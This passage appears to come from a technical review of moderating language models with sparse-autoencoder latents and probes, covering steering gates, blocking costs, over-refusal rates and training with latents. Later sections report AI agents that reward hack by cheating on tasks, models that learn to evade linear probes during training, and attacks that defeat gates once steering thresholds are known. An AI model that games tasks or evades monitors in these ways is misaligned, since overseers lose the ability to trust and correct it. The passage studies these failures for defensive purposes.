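| Pythia-70M | 0.879, 0.803 | 0.68, 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174, 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433, 0.450 |
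| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220, 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209, 0.281 |

The screening helped on both measures in GPT-2 small and on one measure in each of the other models. The largest reduction in collateral spread was 26%, in Llama, while the reduction in Gemma was only 4%. In Gemma, the latents predicted to be clean did no better than randomly chosen ones (0.433 against 0.434), so the screening mostly helped to avoid the worst latents there. Even for the clean group, stability in Gemma and Llama was only about 0.2, meaning that the same edit changed the predictions in quite different ways from one passage to the next.

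The method would help moderators less than the correlations suggest. Duan sampled ordinary latents, while a moderator has only a few candidates to rank. Duan's edits were also mild, and moderation experiments often use much larger strengths. In GPT-2 small, the clean group's advantage in collateral spread was no longer significant when the strength doubled from 1 to 2. The method could still help a team decide which of several threat latents to test first.

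### The dispute over how tangled networks are

The case for SAEs rests on the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into shared space. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged this idea on 15 October 2026 in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in his newsletter. Cammarata argues that most neurons have one central meaning, and that earlier researchers, including himself, missed this because they had poor tools and looked for the wrong kind of explanation.

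Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an early image model that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects V-shapes, which appear in both, though researchers long cited it as proof that neurons mix concepts arbitrarily. He calls the general pattern "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones. One neuron in a language model began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

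In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (apparently the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) have one main function. Another 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In GPT-2 XL, according to the Hindustan Times, he finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, whereas his 2023 project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons. Mowshowitz warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. Goodfire has not yet published the technical paper meant to support the essay.

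Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" (*Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, IBTimes UK, 2026). He thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and that several of its examples still look mixed. He also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does. A neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a dangerous plan when it fires together with a neuron for another harmless concept.

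Cammarata's evidence concerns neurons, and he has not tested whether editing them causes fewer side effects than editing SAE latents. If he is right, side effects are more likely to come from shared use and less likely to come from arbitrary mixing. Deleting the V-shape neuron would still affect both cats and cars, because the network uses it for both. Similarly, the model could use a neuron with a single clear meaning, such as "physical force", when processing a threat, a boxing report and a first-aid guide. Nanda's doubt about complete accounts applies here too, because an operator who deletes such a neuron needs to know everything else the model uses it for.

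## Conditional steering and the use of latents in training

An edit can only damage the replies it is applied to, so an operator can limit the damage by applying it less often. In conditional steering, the edit runs only on requests that a detector flags. Another option is to use latents to choose the training data, so that the released model needs no editing.

### A gate in front of the edit

Conditional steering multiplies the usual edit by a gate $g$ that is either 0 or 1:

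$$x' = x + g(x)\,\alpha\,d, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s(x) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the steering direction, $\alpha$ is the strength, $s(x)$ is the detector's score and $\theta$ is its threshold. Suppose the edit adds 12 units along the direction of a refusal latent. With some invented scores, four requests would fare as follows:

| Request | Score | Units added, θ = 0.5 | Units added, θ = 0.6 |
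|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe for lentil soup | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Open request for help poisoning a neighbour | 0.97 | 12 | 12 |
| A novelist asks how a detective would recognise poisoning | 0.55 | 12 | 0 |
| The poisoning request, disguised as a pharmacy exercise | 0.58 | 12 | 0 |

At both thresholds, the recipe is left unedited and the open request gets the full edit. At a threshold of 0.5, the novelist's borderline question gets the same 12-unit edit as the open request, with all the side effects, because the edit is the same size for any score above the threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.6 leaves the novelist's question unedited, but the disguised request then goes unedited too, and the model's own training is the only protection against it.

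The effect on a whole group of prompts is a weighted average. If the gate opens on a share $q$ of the group, and those prompts are typical of it, then any refusal rate or accuracy $R$ becomes

$$R_{\text{gated}} = (1-q)\,R_{\text{off}} + q\,R_{\text{on}}$$

A good detector makes $q$ large for harmful prompts and small for harmless ones, but it doesn't improve $R_{\text{on}}$, the model's behaviour while the edit is active.

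### Phi-3 Mini with a prompt classifier

O'Brien and colleagues added a gate to their strongest setting for latent 22373, the clamp at 12 that had cut Phi-3 Mini's MMLU accuracy nearly in half. The gate was a separate language model from the WildGuard project that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. For safe prompts, the system bypassed the SAE entirely. The last column below uses the weighted average to estimate how often the gate opened:

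| Measure | Never clamped | Always clamped | Clamped if flagged | Estimated share clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.33% | 96.02% | 85.90% | 73% |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.03% | 68.36% | 9.10% | 5% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.60% | 45.60% | 22.00% | 2% |
| MMLU | 68.80% | 35.98% | 66.19% | 8% |
| GSM8K | 82.50% | 35.56% | 84.69% | none |

The gated model kept about three quarters of the added protection on WildGuard and only a twentieth of the added over-refusal. The 8% for MMLU may be mostly noise, because GSM8K moved by a similar amount in the other direction and a safety classifier should rarely flag school maths.

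The classifier probably caught more than 73% of the unsafe prompts. Openly harmful prompts are the easiest to catch, but Phi-3 Mini already refuses many of them, so steering adds little there. The classifier is most likely to miss the disguised prompts, which most need steering. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the lost protection to missed prompts, and they expect jailbreaks that evade the classifier to defeat the steering too.

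The test favoured the gate because the classifier and many of the prompts came from the same project. The same classifier also judged which replies were refusals. The experiment did not test the obvious alternative of sending a fixed refusal to every flagged prompt.

### Rules made from several conditions

A gate can also use the model's own activations. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a method called CAST that uses two vectors. The condition vector $c$ represents a kind of prompt, and the behaviour vector $v$ pushes the model towards refusal. The gate compares the activation $h$ with its projection onto $c$:

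$$h' = h + f\big(\cos(h,\ \mathrm{proj}_c h)\big)\,\alpha\,v$$

The function $f$ returns 1 on one side of a threshold and 0 on the other. The cosine here equals the absolute cosine between $h$ and $c$, although in practice Lee and colleagues first compress large values in the projection. Both vectors are ordinary directions in activation space rather than SAE latents, but a latent could serve as either.

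The condition vector for harm came from contrasting 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories with everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The behaviour vector came from harmless instructions followed by typical openings of either refusals or helpful answers, so it represents how a reply begins rather than a harmful topic. A search then found the best layer and threshold for the gate.

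| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before and after | Harmless prompts refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8%, 90.7% | 0.0%, 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1%, 86.2% | 5.2%, 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3%, 83.3% | 1.0%, 2.4% |

Without the gate, the same behaviour vector also raised refusals on harmless prompts. The gated results look better than O'Brien's, but the harmless test was easier. The 500 test prompts and the harmless examples used to build the gate all came from Alpaca, so the gate could have done well partly by detecting the dataset, a problem Fomin measured in other detectors. XSTest's alarming but safe questions would have been a harder test.

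Lee and colleagues also built separate condition vectors for hate speech, sexual content, crime planning, legal opinions and health advice. An operator can combine these into rules such as "refuse if the prompt is about hate speech or asks for a legal opinion", and change the rules without retraining the model. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything outside one subject, which could suit a health assistant. The reversal worked better for subjects that differ clearly from the others. Rules can interfere with each other, since one that removes refusals may weaken another that adds them. Each extra condition for refusal also adds false alarms, as each extra latent did in the toxicity classifier.

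### Opening the gate on a share of tokens

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, used SAE latents for both the gate and the edit. They returned to the task of removing dangerous biology knowledge, where Farrell and colleagues had found that clamping latents did no better than the fine-tuning method RMU. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, selects latents whose squared activations are much larger on papers about dangerous biology than on Wikipedia text. For a text of $T$ tokens, it then computes the share of tokens on which at least one selected latent fires:

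$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{some selected latent fires at token } t\big]$$

The gate opens if $\rho$ exceeds a threshold, which the team set at the 95th percentile of $\rho$ on Wikipedia text. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, a 50-token question in which the latents fire on 4 tokens ($\rho = 0.08$) passes unchanged, while one in which they fire on 15 ($\rho = 0.3$) opens the gate. Averaging over the text keeps a single misfire from flagging a long article, as it could with the toxicity classifier in *Qwen-Scope*.

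When the gate opens, the method clamps every selected latent to a large negative value at every token, including tokens where the latent was inactive and Farrell's clamp would have changed nothing. A false alarm therefore causes a larger edit than it would with Farrell's clamp, although false alarms should be rarer with the gate.

The tests on gemma-2-2b-it used Farrell's filter, which kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the answer options, so accuracy before any intervention was 100%.

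| Method | Dangerous biology (WMDP) | Other subjects (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Farrell's clamp, no gate | 59.22% | 99.03% |
| RMU | 50.00% | 99.47% |
| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 29.64% | 99.34% |

Each row shows the setting that removed the most dangerous knowledge while keeping at least 99% of MMLU accuracy, so the values in the last column are similar by design. A further test separated the effect of the gate from that of the choice of latents. Strong clamps on the same latents lowered MMLU accuracy without the gate, but accuracy stayed above 99% with it. Better latent selection lowered accuracy on dangerous questions by about 8% at equal clamp strength.

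The harmless questions came from the same four subjects as in the earlier unlearning studies, so they leave out most of biology. The only losses were in human ageing. For a second test, on cyberattack knowledge, the team replaced computer science with biology among the harmless subjects. Another variant used 20 latents that the researchers found by searching Neuronpedia's descriptions for "Biology", and it also beat RMU. A gate built that way could easily open on a school biology question, and these tests wouldn't reveal it.

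Better evidence of precision comes from the MUSE benchmark, where the material to forget is closely related to the material to keep. In one part, both were BBC news articles. The model's score fell by 98.5% on knowledge from the articles to forget and by 4.2% on knowledge from those to keep. In the other part, the model had to forget the Harry Potter novels but keep what it had learned from a fan encyclopedia. Its score fell by 95% on the novels and rose slightly on the encyclopedia.

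By design, the gate also opens on 5% of Wikipedia texts. If it opened at a similar rate in ordinary traffic, where dangerous requests are rare, most interventions would affect harmless requests. A higher threshold would reduce these interventions, but Muhamed and colleagues found that raising it above the 95th percentile also let more dangerous questions through.

### Gates during the reply

A prompt can look harmless and still lead to a harmful reply, so *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (Yeon, Cinus and colleagues, 2025) adds a gate that keeps checking while the model writes. Its SAE was trained with safety labels and an extra term that encourages neurons that are often active together to have similar weights in a decoder direction. A classifier uses the latents to score the prompt. If the score is high, the system returns a fixed refusal, and if it is low,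 the model answers without steering.

Prompts with scores in between go to the second gate. The classifier scores each new token, and steering starts only after several risky tokens in a row and stops only after several safe ones. This prevents steering from switching on and off at every word. The table shows results for the base version of Llama-3-8B. The gap is the refusal rate on XSTest's unsafe prompts minus the rate on its safe ones.

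| Setting | XSTest gap | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | −0.2 | 74.6% | 79.4% |
| Steering at every token | 58.6 | 62.6% | 65.7% |
| Prompt gate only | 69.4 | 69.1% | 72.6% |
| Both gates | 77.3 | 70.4% | 74.7% |

The two gates together removed about two thirds of the accuracy loss that constant steering caused. Accuracy on trivia and school maths still fell by 4 to 5 points, so the gates presumably still react to some harmless questions. Attackers can also target the gates. The model refused 71% of harmful requests under the strongest attack that didn't use the steering system's internals, but only 52% when the attacker knew the steering directions and the gate thresholds.

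Yeon and colleagues also found that editing activations can weaken a detector that is applied to them afterwards. Moving activations towards the average for safe prompts reduced a harmfulness probe's signal to 0.31 of its original level, yet the model refused only 57.5% of harmful prompts. Their own steering method kept the signal at 0.87 and raised refusals to 95.8%. A system that both steers and monitors should therefore run its detector on the activations before the edit, or be tested to confirm that the detector still works after it.

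### Successors in 2026

Detecting when to steer helps little if the intervention is weak. *BarrierSteer* (2026) tested this on Gemma-2-9B with attacks from HarmBench, which succeeded 19.5% of the time without a defence. Using a learned detector to trigger a fixed steering vector reduced the success rate only to 18.2%, and using one to trigger the removal of a fixed direction reduced it to 12.5%. The paper's method, which calculates a new correction for each activation, reduced it to zero. The comparison measures only attack success, so it doesn't show how the paper's method affects harmless replies.

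Some newer gates change the activations of every prompt. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) applies such a gate to languages with little training data. If the classifier marks a prompt as harmful, the method adds a harmfulness direction taken from languages with plenty of data. Otherwise, it removes the activation's component along that direction. The removal should reduce over-refusal, but it makes a harmful request that the classifier misses more dangerous, because it may remove the signal that would have led the model to refuse.

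Other methods try to make false alarms less damaging. *GAPS* (Haider, 2026) gates each coordinate of the activation separately, steering it only if its current value is more likely under the unwanted concept than under the wanted one. A false alarm should then change fewer coordinates. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers towards a constructive alternative as well as a refusal, so a user whose request set off a false alarm might still get something useful. The same paper describes an earlier method, AlphaSteer, which replaces an on/off switch with a learned edit meant to have little effect on harmless prompts.

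### Choosing training examples with latents

A gate has to run for as long as the model is deployed. Latents can also help before deployment, by showing which kinds of harm the safety training data doesn't cover. *Qwen-Scope* describes such an experiment with Qwen3-8B and its SAE at layer 30.

The team first ran a sample of existing safety prompts through the SAE and recorded which latents fired. A language model then judged from each latent's description whether it was relevant to safety training. Relevant latents that never fired became the main targets. For example, if a latent described as "tampering with medical records" never fired, the existing data probably contained nothing on that subject.

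For each target, a language model wrote a direct prompt from the latent's description, along with disguised versions in the style of jailbreaks. It paired harmful prompts with refusals and harmless ones with helpful answers. The team kept a prompt only if it activated the intended latent, and measured coverage as the share of the target latents $\mathcal{T}$ that at least one example in the dataset $D$ activated:

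$$\text{Cov}(D) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{f \in \mathcal{T}}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{some example in } D \text{ activates } f\big]$$

Targeted examples reached 99.74% coverage, while the same number of untargeted synthetic examples left a substantial share of the latents uncovered. High coverage is partly built in, because the method discards prompts that don't activate their target. The more important test was fine-tuning the model on general instructions plus different sets of safety data:

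| Safety data | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Safety accuracy | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% | 76.58% | 79.00% |
| 8,000 real | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% | 76.25% | 73.71% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 untargeted synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% | 76.08% | 74.45% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 targeted synthetic | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% | 76.58% | 77.03% |
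| 120,000 real | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% | 76.34% | 82.56% |

With 8,000 safety examples, the targeted mix came within a point of the safety accuracy that 120,000 real examples gave. Safety accuracy averages the share of harmful requests the model didn't answer and the share of harmless ones it didn't refuse. The whole gain came from reduced over-refusal. Refusals of harmless requests fell by 14 points compared with real data alone, while the model answered slightly more harmful requests.

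This result is surprising for a method that looks for missing kinds of harm. One possible explanation is that the targeted set also contains harmless prompts that activate safety-related latents, which would teach the model that a safety-related topic alone is no reason to refuse. The experiment doesn't test this explanation or compare latents with a simpler way of finding gaps, such as asking a language model to list rare kinds of harm and writing examples for each.

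Using latents in training requires less of them than steering does, because a latent only has to fire on the right prompts and its decoder direction need not affect refusals. The fine-tuned model can also run without an SAE, and its new behaviour remains when someone downloads the model because it is in the weights. This is still ordinary fine-tuning, though, and it has side effects. Compared with using no safety data, GSM8K scores fell by 2 points with the targeted mix and by 5 with real data alone.

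### Penalising a latent during training

The same team also used latents directly in the training objective. The problem was a model that sometimes switches into the wrong language in the middle of a reply. The researchers identified latents for the unwanted language and added a penalty whenever these became too active:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(f_s(x) - a\big)\Big]$$

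Here $f_s$ is the latent's value before the activation function, $a$ is its average on text in the language being trained, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. With the larger training set, unwanted switches to Chinese fell from 0.81% to 0.22% of replies in Qwen3-1.7B, and from 0.96% to 0.66% in Qwen3-8B.

The researchers decided against using this penalty on endless repetition, where a model gets stuck in a loop. Amplifying certain latents produced loops and suppressing them reduced looping, which showed that these latents cause it. But the same latents were highly active when the model repeated a question on request or listed the options in a multiple-choice task, so a penalty could have damaged these normal uses too. A violence latent that fires on both threats and news reports would present the same problem.

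*Qwen-Scope* amplifies the repetition latents during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good replies and penalises bad ones. The model writes one reply in each group under steering, so that training regularly includes an example of repetition. An earlier attempt to create good examples by steering failed, partly because steering made the text less fluent. That matters little here, because the model learns to avoid the steered reply. A moderation team could try the same approach with toxic replies, although *Qwen-Scope* tests it only on repetition.

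### Whether a detector survives training against it

Training a model to lower a detector's score could make the model less toxic, but it could also teach it to write toxic text without activating the detector. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) tested this with linear probes on Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training.

In their main experiment, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. A probe scored the replies, and DPO trained the model to prefer the one with the lowest score over the one with the highest. For comparison, a separate toxicity classifier chose the pairs by reading only the text. Afterwards, the researchers tested detection with probes they had kept out of training and with new probes trained on the changed model:

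| What chose the preferred reply | Toxic replies | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of replies were toxic. Training with probes reduced this almost as much as training with a text classifier. The probes still worked afterwards, including the one used in training, which kept an AUROC of 0.977. Surprisingly, detection was worst after training with the text classifier, which never used the model's activations.

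Wehner and Fritz describe their results as noisy. The toxicity rates come from a single training run and 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 15% is four replies. If the AUROC values come from the same replies, they depend on very few toxic examples.

A second experiment included the probe's score in the loss while the model trained on toxic comments, much as the penalty on language latents does. With this penalty, 35% of replies were toxic, only slightly fewer than the 38% without it. The probe used for the penalty had an AUROC of 0.942 afterward, compared with 0.974 after ordinary training. New probes reached 0.973. The researchers suspect that the model learned to evade that particular probe slightly. DPO uses the probe only to choose between finished replies, whereas a penalty in the loss steers training directly toward changes to the activations that lower the score.

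AUROC can also stay high when a detector stops catching toxic replies. Suppose a detector flags replies that score above 0.5, and it gives two toxic replies scores of 0.9 and 0.7 and two harmless ones 0.4 and 0.2. After training, the toxic replies score 0.4 and 0.3, and the harmless ones 0.15 and 0.05. AUROC is perfect both times because the toxic replies still rank highest, but the detector no longer flags anything. Wehner and Fritz believe that something like this happened in the second experiment and that a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy. An operator would have to recalibrate the detector after each round of training.

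Wehner and Fritz cite a clearer case of evasion from Gupta and Jenner (2025), where models learned to evade linear probes during reinforcement learning. Probes that used attention or took the maximum over tokens held up better. Toxicity is also an easy case because a text classifier can check the result. Deception may not be visible in the text, so a team that trained against its only deception detector might not notice that the detector had stopped working.

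Fine-tuning can weaken a latent-based defence even when nobody trains against the detector. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the dangerous biology questions themselves, as an attacker with access to a company's fine-tuning service might. Even with Dynamic SAE Guardrails added after this training, the model's accuracy on those questions rose gradually with each pass through the data. Combining the method with RMU kept accuracy close to chance for all ten passes. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model would therefore need to test both the gate and the edit on each customer's version.

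## What blocking, intervening and combining them cost

Blocking (refusing every request that a detector flags) would stop more harmful requests than conditional steering with the same detector, but it would also turn away more harmless users. This follows by arithmetic from the refusal rates that O'Brien and colleagues measured.

### One million requests

In this hypothetical example, a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 10,000 (1%) are harmful and 990,000 are safe. A detector catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. The chatbot's refusal rates are those of Phi-3 Mini on WildGuard. Without steering, the model refuses 58.33% of harmful requests and 6.03% of safe ones. With its refusal latent clamped to 10, it refuses 90.65% of harmful requests and 40.63% of safe ones. The calculation assumes that the detector's errors are independent of the model's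 refusals.

- With no measure, the model fails to refuse 41.67% of 10,000 harmful requests, or 4,167.
- With always-on steering, it fails to refuse 9.35% of them, or 935. The refusal rate on safe requests rises by 34.6 points, which adds about 342,500 refusals.
- With conditional steering, the edit applies to the 9,000 harmful requests that the detector catches, and 9.35% of those (about 842) still go unrefused. Of the 1,000 that it misses, 41.67% (417) go unrefused, for a total of 1,258. The detector also flags 9,900 safe requests, and steering adds refusals on 34.6% of those, or about 3,400.
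- With blocking, only the 1,000 missed requests reach the model, and 417 go unrefused. All 9,900 falsely flagged requests get a refusal, but the model would have refused 6.03% of them anyway, so blocking adds about 9,300.

| Measure | Harmful requests not refused | Extra safe requests refused | Extra safe refusals per harmful request stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,167 | 0 | |
| Always-on steering | 935 | 342,500 | 106 |
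| Conditional steering | 1,258 | 3,400 | 1.2 |
| Blocking | 417 | 9,300 | 2.5 |

Always-on steering does worse than blocking on both counts. WildGuard's safe prompts exaggerate the gap, because many of them imitate jailbreaks. Even at the rates from XSTest, though, always-on steering would cause about 146,500 extra refusals. It would match blocking only if it raised the refusal rate on safe requests by less than one percentage point. The cautious system prompt that O'Brien's team tested would leave 3,050 harmful requests unrefused and add about 119,500 refusals of safe requests, so it also does worse than blocking here.

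### When the ranking changes

Conditional steering and blocking treat every request that the detector misses in the same way. They differ only on flagged requests, all of which blocking refuses. With the same detector and threshold, blocking therefore never lets through more harmful requests than conditional steering, and it never refuses fewer safe ones. An operator choosing between them has to decide how many wrongful refusals are worth accepting to stop one more harmful request. The number of extra safe refusals for each extra harmful request that blocking stops is

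$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,f\,(1-s)}{\pi\,r\,(1-u)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the harmful share of traffic, $r$ is the detector's recall, $f$ is its false-positive rate, and $u$ and $s$ are the shares of harmful and safe requests that the steered model refuses. The formula gives 7.0 in the worked case, but it would give 0.6 if 10% of the traffic were harmful and 70 if only 0.1% were. Blocking therefore suits a service under constant attack, while a service with almost no harmful traffic has more reason to consider a gentler response to each flag.

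Always-on steering doesn't use a detector, so it compares better with the other two methods when the detector is worse. If recall fell below about 78%, blocking would leave more harmful requests unrefused than always-on steering. At 70% recall, blocking would leave 1,250 unrefused and conditional steering 1,905, compared with 935 for always-on steering. False positives matter less to this comparison. At a false-positive rate of 5%, blocking would add 46,500 refusals of safe requests and conditional steering 17,100, both far below the 342,500 for always-on steering.

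The weakest assumption is that the detector and the model fail independently, since a well-disguised request may get past both. If the detector missed only requests that the unsteered model would answer, blocking would leave 1,000 harmful requests unrefused instead of 417, slightly more than always-on steering would. Conditional steering would leave between 1,000 and 1,935, depending on whether the missed requests were also the ones that resist steering. If the detector missed only requests that the model refuses without steering, blocking would leave none.

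False alarms are probably correlated with refusals too, since a safe question about poison can trigger both the detector and a refusal from the model. Blocking would then add fewer refusals, because the model would already have refused more of the flagged requests.

### Combining measures

An operator can also block the more certain flags and steer the less certain ones. Yeon and colleagues' system returns a fixed refusal when a prompt's score is high and may steer only when the score is in the middle. Suppose a stricter threshold on the same detector catches 70% of harmful requests and flags 0.2% of safe ones. The operator then blocks every request the stricter threshold flags and steers the others that the ordinary threshold flags.

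A cascade, like the ones that Google DeepMind and Anthropic describe, sends flagged requests to a second classifier instead. Suppose that it confirms 90% of the harmful ones and clears 90% of the safe ones, and that the operator blocks whatever it confirms. Under the same independence assumption, the results are:

| Response to a flag | Harmful requests not refused | Extra safe requests refused |
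|---|---|---|
| Steer | 1,258 | 3,400 |
| Block the surest flags and steer the rest | 604 | 4,600 |
| Block if a second classifier agrees | 792 | 930 |
| Block | 417 | 9,300 |

The second classifier beats conditional steering on both counts. It would examine only 18,900 requests, or 1.9% of the traffic. Its accuracy is invented, and a real second classifier might miss many of the same disguised requests as the first. Still, anyone proposing conditional steering should compare it with both blocking and a second classifier, because a second classifier also reduces wrongful refusals and doesn't change the model's computation.

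### Wrong answers without a refusal

In these counts, every safe request the model did not refuse is a success, but steering can also make the answer worse. At the clamp of 10, Phi-3 Mini refused none of the test questions, but its accuracy fell by 12.5 points on school maths and by about 5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

If a tenth of the safe requests were maths questions like those in the test, always-on steering would produce about 12,400 more wrong answers. Conditional steering would produce about 124 more if the detector flagged 1% of these questions. It would probably flag fewer, because maths rarely looks harmful. Blocking would refuse the flagged questions instead of answering some of them wrongly.

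Every unrefused harmful request also counts as a failure in these figures, even though a steered model may write something too broken to help anyone, as the base model that Ding and colleagues steered often did. An operator would have to read a sample of the replies to estimate how much harm the 1,258 unrefused requests could do.

### Records, review and appeal

When a system blocks a request, the operator can store the score, the threshold and the model version. If the detector is latent-based, the operator can also store the latents and tokens that triggered the flag. The user sees the refusal and can complain. A reviewer can then read the request, decide whether the flag was right and let the model answer.

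An edited reply is harder to review. Always-on steering edits every reply, so recording that an edit took place doesn't help reviewers find the bad ones. A conditional system can at least record when the gate opened. But to see what the edit changed, a reviewer has to regenerate the reply without it, using the same random choices, because two unedited replies to the same question often differ. The user may not know that there is anything to appeal. A user who received the steered Phi-3 Mini's answer that a building had 270 empty flats, when it had 30, would see only a wrong answer.

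SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) describes GAVEL, a research project that aims to make flags more readable. GAVEL detects small "cognitive elements" in a model's activations, such as "create content" and "personal information", and uses logical rules to combine them into detectors for specific threats, such as phishing attacks. The researchers want to share the elements and rules openly, as security teams do with rulesets for Snort and YARA, two tools that detect intrusions and malware.

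Labelled SAE latents could serve as conditions in similar rules. A rule might flag a message when the latents for threats and for addressing the reader both fire, unless a latent for quotation fires too. A reviewer could see which condition failed and propose a correction. But labels can be as imprecise as those Weng and colleagues produced, which would make the rule less trustworthy.

### Delay, computing and access

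A detector that reads activations can be far cheaper than one that reads text. According to Kramár and colleagues, the cost could double if a second language model, as capable as the one that writes the replies, monitors every interaction. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size, with almost no extra computation. Retraining the main model's final layer as a detector worked better still, outperforming separate classifiers a quarter of the main model's size.

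An SAE takes more compute to run than a probe. The encoder that O'Brien's team used on Phi-3 Mini has about 75 million weights (24,576 latents times 3,072 dimensions), roughly 2% of the model's 3.8 billion. A linear probe at the same layer has 3,072 weights. A detector that uses only 20 latents can skip the rest of the encoder if each latent has its own threshold, but with TopK it has to compute all the latents to find the largest ones. Steering by a fixed amount needs no encoder, since it only adds one vector per token.

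Delay depends mostly on where the check happens. Blocking a prompt saves the time and computation needed to generate a reply. Checking the reply means either holding text back until the check finishes or stopping the model partway through. Conditional steering avoids that interruption, but it needs the detector's score before the model generates the tokens it is supposed to change, and the server has to apply the edit to some requests but not to others it is processing at the same time.

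A company that rents a closed model can't read or change its latents, so it has to rely on text classifiers unless the provider offers more. A provider can offer a detector's scores with little risk, but a control that lets customers turn a harmful latent down could also let them turn it up. Goodfire addressed this risk before releasing Ember, a service that gave customers access to features inside language models. According to its *Our approach to safety*, the company kept ordinary customers from using features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, and required safety researchers to apply for access.

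### Upkeep when the model changes

An SAE fits the activations of one model. After an update, the same latent may fire on different text, or its direction may have a different effect. The amount of work this causes depends on the tool:

| Tool | Work after the operator replaces the model |
|---|---|
| Separate text classifier | Keep it and check its threshold against the new model's replies |
| Linear probe | Run the stored labelled texts through the new model and train the probe again |
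| Detector based on latents | Train or obtain a new SAE, then find and label the latents again and set new thresholds |
| Intervention on latents | Do everything that the latent detector needs, then choose a new strength and repeat the tests of refusals, knowledge, maths and writing |

An operator can't safely skip the last round of tests for an intervention. A slightly higher clamp ruined Llama 3.1 8B's performance on school maths, so a clamp strength that was safe in one version could be harmful in the next. A detector with an outdated threshold flags too much or too little, but it doesn't change the model's answers to unflagged requests.

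Frequent updates also make SAEs less economical. Tillman and Mossing point out that SAE-based monitoring needs extra computation for training, while prompted probing needs it for every request because it adds a question about the text before reading the activations. Suppose that training an SAE takes as much computation as 50 million of these extra questions, and the service handles 10 million requests a month. The SAE then has to stay in use for five months to make up for its training, which it can't do if the company replaces its model every three months.

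The technique may change as well as the model. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire's founders explain their research shift from SAEs to the geometric structure of a model's internal representations.

### What companies use

The activation monitors that Google DeepMind and Anthropic described in 2026 are trained probes. Kramár and colleagues consider cyberattack requests a particularly difficult case, because it is hard to prevent harm without flagging too much legitimate work. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), combining a probe with a classifier can greatly reduce the computation needed and reduce errors.

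The Japanese company Rakuten uses probes on SAE latents to detect personal information, rather than harmful content, in the data its AI agents handle. It then filters that information out before any further processing. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (October 2025) describes this as one of the first uses of SAEs with a production AI model. The probes were trained on synthetic examples, and Goodfire found that they transferred to real customer data much better than other probes did. They also did better on noisy text and non-English text. Goodfire reports that they perform comparably to a language model judge at between 1/15 and 1/500 of the cost.

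This is the best evidence that latents can be worth using in a live detector. It conflicts with several academic comparisons, in which SAE probes lost more accuracy than probes on raw activations when the type of text changed. Personal data may be an easier target, since names, addresses and phone numbers are usually visible in a few tokens. Goodfire sells interpretability tools and was reporting on its own project, but its staff do not claim a general advantage for SAEs. According to Web Directions' interview summary, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, two of them discussed how SAEs fall short of probes on raw activations in certain detection tasks.

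Goodfire's newer monitoring work doesn't depend on SAE latents. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) concerns AI agents that cheat on their tasks, for instance by copying a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem themselves. The researchers found a direction that accompanies cheating by taking the difference between average activations on simple synthetic code examples. To check what the direction meant, they looked for the internet texts that activated it most, one of which describes computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests. Probes based on the signal caught cheating that a language model reading the agents' written reasoning had missed. Goodfire proposes pausing the run or repairing the faulty task in response, neither of which edits the model's activations.

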